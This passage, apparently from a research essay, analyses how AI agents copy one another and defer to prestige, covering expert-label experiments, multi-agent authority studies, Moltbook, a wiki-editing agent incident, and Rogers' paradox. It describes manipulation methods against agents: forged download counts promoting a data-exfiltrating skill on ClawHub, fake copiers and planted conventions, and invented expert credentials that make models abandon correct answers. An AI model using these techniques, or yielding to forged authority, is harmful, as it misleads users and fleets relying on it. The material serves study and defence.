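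If ten demonstrators each have a success score of 1, the first learner picks each of them with probability 0.10. The chance that the next learner makes the same choice depends on a, the weight on success. It is 0.11 if a = 0.9, 0.18 if a = 0.5 and 0.53 if a = 0.1, so one arbitrary choice is enough to create a favourite when a is low.

When all learners judge and weigh success in the same way, the process is equivalent to a Pólya urn. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Early draws matter most, because each added ball changes the mixture less as the urn fills. The proportions eventually settle at values determined largely by early luck.

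Concentration runs away when success counts for little. Egozi and Ram measure this with the effective population size, a quantity from genetics that shows how strongly chance affects a population. Here it is approximately

aN + (1 − a).

With 1,000 learners, the effective population size is 1,000 if only success counts, 101 if a = 0.1 and 11 if a = 0.01. In the last case, a few demonstrators attract most of the copiers, so traits rise and fall by chance as they would in a population of 11.

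Prestige bias gives no trait an advantage on average, because a demonstrator's expected number of copiers depends only on how likely the first learner is to choose it. Conformist bias, by contrast, favours whichever trait is already common, and copying success pushes the population steadily towards the better trait. Egozi and Ram compare copying success to natural selection and prestige bias to genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are.

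The table applies their formula to a trait that starts with one user in 1,000 and has a success score 2% higher or lower than the established trait's. A trait with no advantage would replace the established trait 0.10% of the time.

| Weight on success (a) | Better trait takes over | Worse trait takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | Practically never |
| 0.1 | 0.41% | 0.007% |
| 0.01 | 0.12% | 0.08% |

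At the lowest weight, the better trait is only about one and a half times as likely to take over as the worse one. When prestige is strong, the takeovers that do occur are also faster, which leaves less time to notice a bad one.

Prestige can still be worth following if the first learners judge for themselves. In one of Egozi and Ram's simulations, each learner gave success whichever weight would bring the learner closest to the best trait. Learners relied less on success when more of the others had already chosen, and their error fell to 0.046, compared with more than 0.74 when everyone used the same fixed weight. However, the simulation calculated these weights from the true value of the best trait, which real learners do not know, and no one forged the count of earlier copiers.

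A further calculation, not from Egozi and Ram, shows the effect of fake copiers. Suppose 100 honest demonstrators each have a success score of 1, and someone adds a planted demonstrator with a score of 0 and ten fake copiers. If a = 0.1, the honest demonstrators have a combined weight of 10 and the planted one has a weight of 9, so the next learner picks the planted one with probability 9/19, or 0.47. Without the fakes, nobody would pick it. Its expected share of learners stays at 47% however many follow, because each real copier adds to the count that later learners see. If a = 0.5, the same ten fakes attract only 9% of learners. Egozi and Ram suggest that demonstrators with many followers and little skill may draw attention to their followers, which amounts to lowering a.

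### What an expert label does

Experiments on AI agents usually present standing as a label in the text, such as "expert" or "professor", which an attacker can add in a few words. They usually do not show other agents deferring to anyone, so they test how much weight a model gives to standing it cannot check, which is only part of prestige bias.

An agent that hears an expert disagree may change its answer because of the expertise or just because of the disagreement. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, separated these effects using 1,989 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. Each model answered, then reconsidered its answer under three conditions: with no disagreement, after reading that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and after reading the same about an assistant specialised in the field. Neither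 assistant gave reasons. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and how much the expert label changed final accuracy compared with anonymous disagreement.

| Model | No disagreement | Anonymous | Expert | Label's effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4% | 11.5% | 18.4% | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5% | 13.4% | 11.5% | +2.4 |
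| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 18.1% | 23.4% | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 13.0% | 18.0% | −0.9 |

All five models became less accurate than in their first answers when a source labelled as an expert disagreed with them. The drop ranged from 1.9 points for Mistral 7B to 16.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The expert label accounted for about half of GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop but none of Claude Sonnet 4's, which came from the disagreement itself, regardless of who disagreed.

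Changing answers mostly hurts a model that is usually right. GPT-4o-mini got 87% of its first answers right, or 870 in 1,000. After expert disagreement, it abandoned 16.9% of those right answers (147) and corrected 28.2% of the 130 wrong ones (37). It was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but would have had to be almost seven times as likely to break even.

In a stricter test, Tang and Lin gave the anonymous assistant and the expert the same two-sentence argument, so that only the description of the source differed. The expert label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by an average of 2.0 for four newer models. Among the newer models, when the other assistant gave no argument, GPT-5.6-terra changed 6.8% of its answers after anonymous disagreement and 13.6% after expert disagreement,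 while Claude Opus 4.8 changed about 3% in either case and lost no accuracy.

Giving weight to an expert is reasonable if people who use that label are usually reliable, but the models also respond to unsupported claims about reliability. When the prompt added that the expert might be wrong, the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 changed fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. Claiming that the expert had answered similar questions correctly raised this share for all five models in that test, though the increase was clear for only two. An attacker can omit the warning and invent the track record.

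Higher claimed ranks tend to have larger effects. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions, each followed by one line saying which answer a person of a stated rank favoured. The clearest pattern came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if it came from a first-year medical student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a board-certified physician. A physician's correct suggestion raised accuracy by 38.1 points. The model therefore gained about as much from deferring to an honest physician as it lost from deferring to a dishonest one, and the prompt gave it no way to tell them apart.

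Larger models seem less affected by status. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) simulated conversations between pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, in which one tried to persuade the other. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded. With Llama 3.1 8B, persuaders succeeded 26.6% of the time when they had the higher status and 20.5% when they had the lower, a gap of 6.1 points. With Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was 1.6 points. The gap also shrank with size in the Qwen and Mistral families, although it fell only from 4.1 to 3.3 points between Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B. GPT-5 had a gap of 2.5 points.

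Instructing GPT-5 to ignore status cut its gap to 0.2 points, but persuasion then succeeded less than 2% of the time, no matter who attempted it. The instruction seems to have made the model resist almost all persuasion, which would also prevent it from learning from a real expert.

### Authority within a group of agents

Developers often give agents titles such as "supervisor" or "expert" to divide up work. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how such titles affect discussion. Two agents spent 12 turns debating which of two texts was better. One always had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. Both ran on either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1.

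The untitled agent usually moved towards its partner's opening opinion. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, agreement rose between the first and fourth turns by about 2 points when the partner was a judge, a foreman or management, and by about 8 points when the partner's title suggested expertise or personal respect, such as specialist or mentor. With DeepSeek R1, the untitled agent ended up agreeing with its partner in at least 91% of discussions, whatever the partner's title.

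To find out why, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two untitled agents and changed only the second agent's title. With GPT-4o, the agents' opening judgements agreed 91% of the time when neither had a title, but 54% when the second was a judge and 65% when it was an expert. The titled agents were less willing to go along with the first agent. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority in these discussions comes mainly from titled agents holding their position while untitled ones give way. A titled agent therefore behaves somewhat like a committed agent, and a strategic agent could hold its position just as firmly without a title. It would have to take a side, because untitled GPT-4o agents did not follow partners that rated the two texts equally.

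Those discussions had no correct answer, so they could not show harm. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested agents on a medical task that had one. Five agents handled a patient's case in sequence. The first added risk scores, and the second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan. The third played a senior clinician whose prompt made it distrust data and propose a wrong plan. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and similar dangers, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

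In ten runs, the final plan was correct every time. In ten other runs, the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, while warning them that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was wrong every time, although the correct recommendation was still in the record. The clinician's bias was the same in both conditions, so the added description caused the change. Ten runs per condition are too few to estimate the error rates precisely, but a change from no errors to ten is far too large to be due to chance. The checker's narrow role also gave it little room to object on medical grounds.

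Agents can also treat popularity as a sign of authority. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, seven agents gathered news from popular outlets, three checked specialist sources, and another agent decided whether a story was true. The story was false but had many views and likes, and the deciding agent accepted it in six of ten runs. Because the agents using popular outlets also outnumbered those checking specialist sources, the experiment does not show how much popularity contributed on its own.

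### Forged popularity on ClawHub

In two demonstrations in early 2026, security researchers forged popularity on ClawHub, a working registry where anyone can publish a skill for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw (previously called Clawdbot, then Moltbot). Each time, they exploited a flaw in the registry's download counter to promote a skill of their own.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported the earlier demonstration by Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln. O'Reilly raised a skill's download count to more than 4,000, which put it at the top of the download chart. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it. The skill contained a backdoor that O'Reilly had designed to be harmless, and O'Reilly ended the experiment. The developers chose the skill themselves, and O'Reilly told The Stack that the site encouraged them to sort skills by popularity.

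*Hijacking trust* describes the later demonstration, by Silverfort. The company sells security products and uses the report to promote a plugin that checks skills before installation. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then requested more than 20,000 false downloads of it. The skill rose to first in its category within minutes. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies, and each time sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

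The 3,900 figure counts runs, and one installed copy can run many times, so fewer than 3,900 people installed the skill. Silverfort attributes the installations to users who found the skill in the rankings. Agents then ran it, but this does not show that they chose it. Neither demonstration included an identical skill with an accurate download count, so the share of installations caused by the forged downloads is unknown.

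In a separate test, Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted skill and gave its top score in the search results as the reason. That score combined a skill's number of downloads with how well its description matched the request, so the agent was relying partly on popularity. This was a single trial, and the planted skill might have ranked first on its description alone.

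Deleting false downloads from a counter doesn't necessarily remove the lead they created. In the earlier calculation with ten fake copiers and a = 0.1, about 474 of the next 1,000 learners would be expected to copy the planted demonstrator. If someone then deleted the ten fakes, the next learner would still copy it with a probability of about 0.47, because its real copiers would keep it in the lead. To undo such an attack, a registry would also have to discount the genuine downloads that followed the false ones.

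## Which rule AI agents follow when they copy

Each copying rule has its own weakness, so the best attack on a fleet depends on which rule its agents follow. For example, a forged download count can steer only agents that pay attention to downloads. If an attacker supplies a tenth of the choices that agents see, proportional copiers adopt the attacker's option 10% of the time, while agents with the strongest conformist bias in the three-demonstrator model adopt it only 2.8% of the time. Agents with a payoff bias might adopt it almost always or almost never, depending on the result the attacker reports. Researchers disagree about which of these rules AI agents follow.

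### Three choices on the German wikis

The most complete record of AI agents copying one another outside a laboratory comes from the German wikis that OpenAI's agents edited in May and June 2026. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

Each agent had to look up numbers on public statistics websites to answer five or six versions of one question. It had to wait between versions, usually for ten to ninety minutes. Many agents had the same task at about the same time, so answers left by those ahead were useful to those behind.

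After removing three accounts flagged as human, De Marzo and colleagues had 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. Their main analysis covers 5,929 of these edits, made under the 1,201 usernames with at least one edit on a page about a test question. Many of the other usernames belonged to agents with a different purpose, including 753 used during one evening to save links to a government data set. Including the other usernames did not change the conclusions.

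An agent first had to decide where to write. The wiki had no index, and 88% of its pages had no links leading to them, so agents found pages by guessing their names or by reading the list of latest edits, which De Marzo and colleagues call the feed. About a third of the agents started a new page with their first edit about a test question, and the rest added to an existing one. When agents added to a page they had not edited before, that page was in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how many of those lines each page held. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 means exactly proportional copying and 0 means a page's share of the feed made no difference.

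Agents also had to choose a username. They built names out of capitalised pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08, and only 6% of the pieces had never appeared in an earlier name. If 20% of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too.

Finally, De Marzo and colleagues studied how agents worded their notes. They took 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question, and measured how often an agent's first use matched the forms already on the page. The table shows the slopes for three kinds of wording, along with the floors, which are the rates at which agents wrote a form even when only the competing form was on the page.

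| Kind of wording | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors | Slope implied by the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | R4 or #4 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Near-synonyms | deadline or horizon | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Typographic habits | CONFIRMED or confirmed | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

De Marzo and colleagues attribute the floors to the model's own habits. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. If ρ is the share of form A on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the floors of the two forms, the probability of writing A is

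μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

An agent therefore follows its own habit with probability μ_A + μ_B and otherwise copies A or B in proportion to how often it sees each. With floors of μ_A = 0.05 and μ_B = 0.04, an agent that sees A in 60% of cases writes A with probability 0.596.

If this rule were exact, each slope would equal 1 minus the sum of the floors. That is nearly true for coined names and near-synonyms, but the slope for typographic habits is steeper than this. The difference may not be meaningful, because De Marzo and colleagues fitted the slopes to each agent's first use and the floors to all uses. It could also come from a mild conformist bias, which a straight-line fit cannot show.

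Agents relied most on the page in front of them, then on the feed, and least on older material. When a piece's share of the last 30 usernames was ten points higher, newcomers' use of it was 8.3 points higher. The same difference in the 30 usernames before those went with a 1.9-point increase. In a separate comparison, the names of earlier writers on the page had a coefficient of 0.64, and names in the feed had 0.37. In 348 cases, the more common form on the page differed from the more common form in recent uses elsewhere. Agents followed the page in 72% of these cases.

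### Why new conventions are easy to plant

The floors determine how long a planted form lasts. The calculation below applies De Marzo and colleagues' rule to a page that starts with three planted uses of one form, though the calculation itself is not from their work. Each later agent reads the whole page and adds one use. The calculation assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which the agents' habits always favour the rival form.

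| Sum of the floors | Expected share of planted form after 100 uses | After 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.09 (coined names) | 74% | 60% |
| 0.28 (typographic habits) | 39% | 20% |

When the floors are zero, no agent writes the rival form unless it has seen it, so every later use copies the planted form. With larger floors, the model's habits gradually bring the rival form back. A model has habits about capital letters and thousands separators, but it is unlikely to have one about a newly invented label, so whoever writes first can set the convention for new things.

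De Marzo and colleagues warn that the new things agents copy include procedures, names and claims about the right answer, but they measured only page choices, usernames and wording. An agent that can look up a number may copy a wrong one less readily than it copies "R4".

Because agents follow the page over the feed, a planted form also spreads less widely. Two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match on the same page than on different pages. Pages on the wiki developed their own conventions, so an attacker who changed one page did not automatically change the rest. But a new page had no conventions yet, and its first writer tended to follow the feed. An attacker could therefore reach many new pages at once by posting while few others were writing.

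### Agreement without copying

Some of this pattern could have arisen without any copying, because agents with the same question needed the same page. When many agents had questions about OECD data, OECD pages would have filled much of the feed, and many newcomers would have had OECD questions too. Just by looking for their own task, these newcomers would have chosen OECD pages roughly in proportion to those pages' share of the feed. "OECD" was also common in usernames on 20 June, perhaps for the same reason.

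Wording is better evidence of copying, because a question about OECD data does not determine whether an agent writes "deadline" or "horizon". When an agent had used one near-synonym and then wrote on a page that favoured the other, it used the page's word 77% of the time, which a fixed habit cannot explain. For coined names and typographic habits, agents followed the page about half the time and otherwise kept their own earlier form.

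The wiki's operator has since published a log of page requests, which comes closer to recording what agents read. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) used it to study newcomers who first wrote on a page with none of the markers agents used to coordinate. Among those who adopted a marker, 40.2% had previously requested another page that contained one, compared with 31.7% of those who did not. Lütje at first took this as evidence of transmission but withdrew that interpretation, partly because agents chose which pages to open and shared many habits. About 60% of adopters had no recorded earlier request for such a page, and they may have seen a marker in the feed or come up with it themselves.

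Agents may also have read one another's notes elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it is unconfirmed.

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily an analysis of the wiki data can find coordination that isn't there. Murtuza's first test took pairs of edits made close together on the same page and checked whether more of them came from different agents than chance would produce. The result looked highly significant (p ≈ 0.0005), but the code had already discarded every pair written by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. Shuffling the agents' names could only lower that count, so the test would have found coordination in any data.

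When Murtuza paired edits without regard to who had written them, the result reversed, and edits close together came from the same agent more often than expected by chance. This suggests that a single busy agent could make a page prominent in the feed, which is the cue that newcomers seemed to follow. Copying is still possible, because an agent can copy a note that someone else left hours earlier.

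### A search game with visible payoffs

Agents received no reward for choosing either "R4" or "#4", so the wiki's wording data cannot show whether agents prefer options with higher payoffs. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* describes a game in which choices had different payoffs. Sixteen agents searched a 101-by-101 grid for 15 rounds. Each location had a hidden payoff of up to 100. From the second round on, each agent saw its own earlier locations and payoffs and those of its three neighbours in the network.

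All the agents ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One version used the default prompt, and the other added an instruction to choose the first location at random. The experimenters compared the agents with two statistical search programs that saw the same information, and with people who had played the game on different grids in an earlier experiment. The correlation in the table measures whether individuals that copied more also earned more.

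| Players | Copying rate | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language-model agents, random start | 86% | 0.42 |
| Statistical search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in payoff that goes along with variation in copying, is about 6% for agents with the default prompt, 18% for those with a random start and 48% for people. The paper concludes that the language-model agents mostly copied their neighbours' positions and gave little weight to the neighbours' payoffs. They also used the information less effectively than the search programs did. By the last round, groups of agents with the default prompt had found a payoff of at least 99 in 25% to 54% of games, depending on the difficulty of the grid, compared with 91% to 99% for the programs.

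The experimenters' measure of copying weakens this conclusion. They counted a guess as copied if it was within three cells of any neighbour's previous guess. Once a group has gathered in one area, almost every guess counts as copied, including those of an agent that stays where it is. Agents with the default prompt also chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first guesses, so they were close together before they had seen anything to copy. The higher correlation after a random start suggests that this crowding explains part of the difference between agents and people.

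The correlation also does not show whom an agent followed. A more direct test would count how often an agent moved towards the neighbour with the highest payoff when its three neighbours were in different places. The results come from one model and one basic prompt, so other agents may use payoffs better.

Payoffs seem to matter more when researchers ask models which rule they would follow. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, gave six families of language models a choice between three rules for finding someone to imitate. Each rule first selects a group and then a member of it. One favours successful groups, another successful individuals, and the third both. On average, the models preferred the third. But all three rules used payoffs, so we cannot tell from the answers whether models would choose a high payoff over a large majority. Models may also act differently from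 how they answer.

### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, as people do on Reddit. If agents copy what others approve of, votes should change what they write. Two studies of the site came to opposite conclusions about whether votes have this effect.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether an agent's posts became more like its popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the top and bottom 30% by score. A language model converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that they could measure the distance between posts. They then checked how the agent's next ten posts compared. Their measure, net progress, is

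(change in distance from unpopular posts) − (change in distance from popular posts).

If an agent's average distance from its popular posts falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and its distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.20 to 0.26, its net progress is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation to find out what chance would produce. The real results centred on zero and looked almost the same as the shuffled ones.

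Li and colleagues also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on. This comparison is closer to a test of copying than the vote test is, because it concerns what an agent takes from others rather than how it reacts to its own success.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and looked at what each did after its highest-scoring post. Among the most popular agents, about 60% of posts came after that point, compared with about 35% among agents of middling popularity. The average similarity between agents' posts and their descriptions of themselves also fell, from 0.345 before the top post to 0.256 after it. It fell for 71% of the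 9,214 agents in this comparison.

Feng and colleagues give no chance baseline for either measure, and chance could explain much of what they found. Suppose votes have no effect and each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its top one. On average, a share of (n − 1)/(2n) of its posts would then come after the top one. That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and nearly 50% for one with hundreds. Agents that post more would therefore have higher figures even if they ignored votes. Only the 60% figure is higher than expected by chance, and it could arise without any response to votes if early posts tended to score higher.

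Time could also explain the change in content. Feng and colleagues found that agents' posts and comments drifted away from their self-descriptions during their first week, with average similarity falling from 0.509 to 0.476. Comparing an agent's content before and after almost any post might therefore show a decline in similarity. Standardised messages for creating a digital token also made up 57% of the posts in the data, and 96% of those on 9 February. If the comparison includes these messages, an agent that started posting them after its top post would seem to have abandoned its description because of the votes.

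The two sets of measurements can both be right, because an agent can drift away from its self-description without moving towards its popular posts. Li and colleagues have the stronger evidence on whether votes change what agents write about, because they compared their results with chance. They did not test whether votes make agents post more often.

Their finding may reflect what the agents saw more than how they respond to it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads and that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. They also write that the agents had no memory between sessions, whereas Li and colleagues list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory. An agent that doesn't see or remember its scores cannot respond to them, whatever rule it would otherwise follow.

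Agents on Moltbook did respond to instructions. By default, each one fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the site's instruction files and found that new posting limits changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. The cues agents use may therefore depend on the program that runs them as well as on the model.

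### How much of Moltbook was people

People could direct their agents' posts, so some of the activity on Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents learn. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to estimate how much from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by the average interval, and classed values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while 29.9% fell in between.

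These thresholds can misclassify agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts a random fifth of the time has a value of 0.89, so it doesn't count as autonomous even if no person is involved. Random skipping cannot raise the value above 1, but a long interruption can. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours in early February. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent with 20 other intervals of exactly four hours has a value of about 1.4 and counts as human-influenced, even though its schedule is perfectly regular.

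Ning Li used the shutdown to check the method, because operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits with people returning first. But the paper also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before people did, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation.

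The percentages are also shares of authors, not of activity. Autonomous agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day and human-influenced ones 5.0 times, so the autonomous agents' share of posts was probably larger than their share of authors. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that the security firm Zenity Labs judged the network to be relatively small and probably inflated by automation and people running several accounts.

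Human prompting and scripts could bias the measurements in either direction. A person who prompts an agent to post more after a success would make the agent appear to respond to votes. Scripts that ignore votes would hide any response by other agents. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for or against any of the copying rules.

### Why an adoption curve does not identify a rule

Often the only available data show how many members of a population have adopted an option over time. Adoption commonly follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. This curve does not prove that any member has a conformist bias, a tendency to follow the majority. Payoff bias alone produces such a curve when a rare option has a higher payoff than the established one. Agents that never observe one another also produce one if most of them discover the option at around the same time. Conformist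 bias works against rare options, so something else must have helped an option that climbs from 1%.

A response curve is more informative because it relates each choice to the visible share. But it can also mislead if researchers observe the shares instead of setting them. Suppose half the pages on a wiki concern tasks that suit form A and the other half tasks that suit form B. Agents ignore one another and use the suitable form 90% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know about the two kinds of task looks at pages with three earlier uses and records what the next agent writes.

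| Earlier uses of A | Visible share of A | Probability that the next agent writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.90 |

The curve is S-shaped. When two of the three earlier uses are A, the next agent writes A more than two-thirds of the time, as a conformist would. But the earlier uses do not influence the next agent and only indicate which kind of task the page concerns. A straight line fitted to these data would have a slope of 0.84, within the range that De Marzo and colleagues found on the wiki.

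Agents may also follow a different rule from the one their population's curve suggests. Suppose each agent adopts A as soon as A's share passes that agent's threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When A's share is 0.6, 60% of the agents have a threshold below 0.6 and adopt A. The population appears to copy proportionally, although each agent follows a threshold rule.

Simulations that reproduce a population's behaviour have a similar weakness, because different rules can lead to the same result. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that either started a page or picked a random line from the feed. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten writers, compared with 9.7% on the wiki. Agents that instead looked for their own task might produce a similar distribution. Their simulation of usernames produced 252 distinct name pieces, compared with 256 on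 the wiki, but they had chosen the rate of invention partly to match the wiki's number.

### Varying the cues independently

To find out which rule agents follow, researchers need to set the cues themselves and vary them independently. On a skill registry, the most popular skills may also work best and come from the best-known publishers, so an agent that installs one could be responding to its popularity, its results or its publisher. An experiment can separate these cues by showing the same agent a popular skill with poor results, or an unpopular one from a well-known publisher.

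One equation can represent all four copying rules for such an experiment. Let p be the visible share of option A, and let P be the probability that the agent chooses it. Then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = h + α ln(p/(1 − p)) + s × payoff gap + w × ln(standing ratio).

Here h is the agent's own leaning, the payoff gap is A's reported payoff minus B's, and the standing ratio is the average standing of A's users divided by that of B's. If the other terms are zero, α = 1 gives proportional copying and α > 1 gives conformist bias. A positive s indicates payoff bias, and a positive w indicates prestige bias. The experiment would also have to test the equation's assumption that the cues add up in this way.

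Suppose an agent with α = 1 and no preference of its own sees 75% of demonstrators using A. If it ignores payoffs and standing, it chooses A 75% of the time. If it takes payoffs into account (s = 1) and A's reported payoff is one unit lower than B's, it chooses A 52% of the time. If it also takes standing into account (w = 1) and A's users have twice the standing of B's, it chooses A 69% of the time. A researcher who varied only one cue could not distinguish this agent from several others that follow different rules.

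Some visible shares make it much easier than others to tell proportional copying from conformity. At a 60–40 split, a proportional copier chooses A with probability 0.60, and a full-strength conformist in the three-demonstrator model does so with probability 0.648. An experiment would need about 800 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. At a 75–25 split, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.84, and about 150 choices would be enough.

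Researchers have mostly varied one cue at a time. De Marzo and other co-authors set the visible share in laboratory experiments on pairs of opinions and found S-shaped tanh curves, so hidden differences between tasks cannot explain the conformity they measured. The slopes below 1 on the wiki may reflect a different model or a different kind of choice, since the laboratory agents had little information besides the list of opinions. Tang and Lin varied the source of an answer, and Han varied the recorded outcome of an earlier request, but neither study varied the share of other agents that agreed.

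A full experiment would give agents a real task with consequences and run them in the same program that operators use. It would vary the number of messages independently of the number of agents that wrote them, and vary whether the information appears on the current page, in a feed or in older records. It would also log what each agent opened, because otherwise an agent that never looked at a cue could appear to have rejected it.

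## Whether copying pays a fleet, and what it does to diversity

A fleet's operator can avoid most exploitation by having the agents copy less, but if copying helps the fleet a lot, the operator will keep them copying and they will stay exposed. Copiers succeeded in the social learning strategies tournament, but this doesn't show that copying helps a fleet, because a strategy can beat its rivals while leaving everyone worse off.

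### Rogers' paradox

The standard argument that copying need not help a population comes from *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* by the anthropologist Rogers (1988), who imagined a species in which some individuals put effort into learning from the environment and others copy a member of the previous generation. When copiers are rare, they almost always copy individual learners, so their information is only one generation old and they spend no effort searching for it. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment and the information would eventually be worthless.

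Copying therefore spreads until copiers do no better than individual learners. Individual learners do equally well however many others copy, so at that point every agent does as well as it would have if none had ever copied.

*Model 18* works through an example. As in the earlier comparison of searching and copying, an individual learner is correct half the time and has a fitness of 1.30, but the environment now has a 10% chance of changing in each generation. Let x be the share of copiers and q the share of the population that behaves correctly. A copier is correct if its demonstrator was and the environment has not changed since. In the long run, then,

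q = 0.5(1 − x) + 0.9xq,

which gives q = 0.5(1 − x)/(1 − 0.9x). A copier's expected fitness is 1 + 0.9q.

| Share of copiers | Share behaving correctly | Copier's fitness | Individual learner's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 17% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |

Copying stops spreading once 83% of agents copy. Only a third of the population then behaves correctly, compared with half if nobody copied, and the effort saved on search exactly offsets the lost knowledge.

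The average is highest, at about 1.36, when 55% of the population copies. If members choose for themselves, the population won't stay at that mix, because each individual learner could earn more by switching to copying. But an operator who writes the instructions for a whole fleet could keep it there.

The same formulas show what a strategic agent could do, although *Model 18* does not include one. Suppose 10% of the demonstrators that copiers see are planted and always wrong. If the honest agents keep copying at the old rate, the copiers' fitness falls to 1.21. If they respond to their lower fitness by copying less, the share of copiers settles at 65% and everyone's fitness returns to 1.30. Once a third of the visible demonstrators are planted, copying no longer gives any advantage. In this model, an attacker does lasting harm only to agents that don't adjust how much they copy.

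### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers listed abilities that the model leaves out: favouring successful individuals or useful behaviours when copying, improving a behaviour after copying it, and judging the available information before deciding how to learn. Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the paradox by adding one or more of these abilities.

According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying raises a population's average fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or less demanding. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) describes a learner that meets this condition by copying first and searching for itself only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. This strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. It can fail to become established if copying is very inaccurate or much more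 demanding than searching, or if the environment is highly variable.

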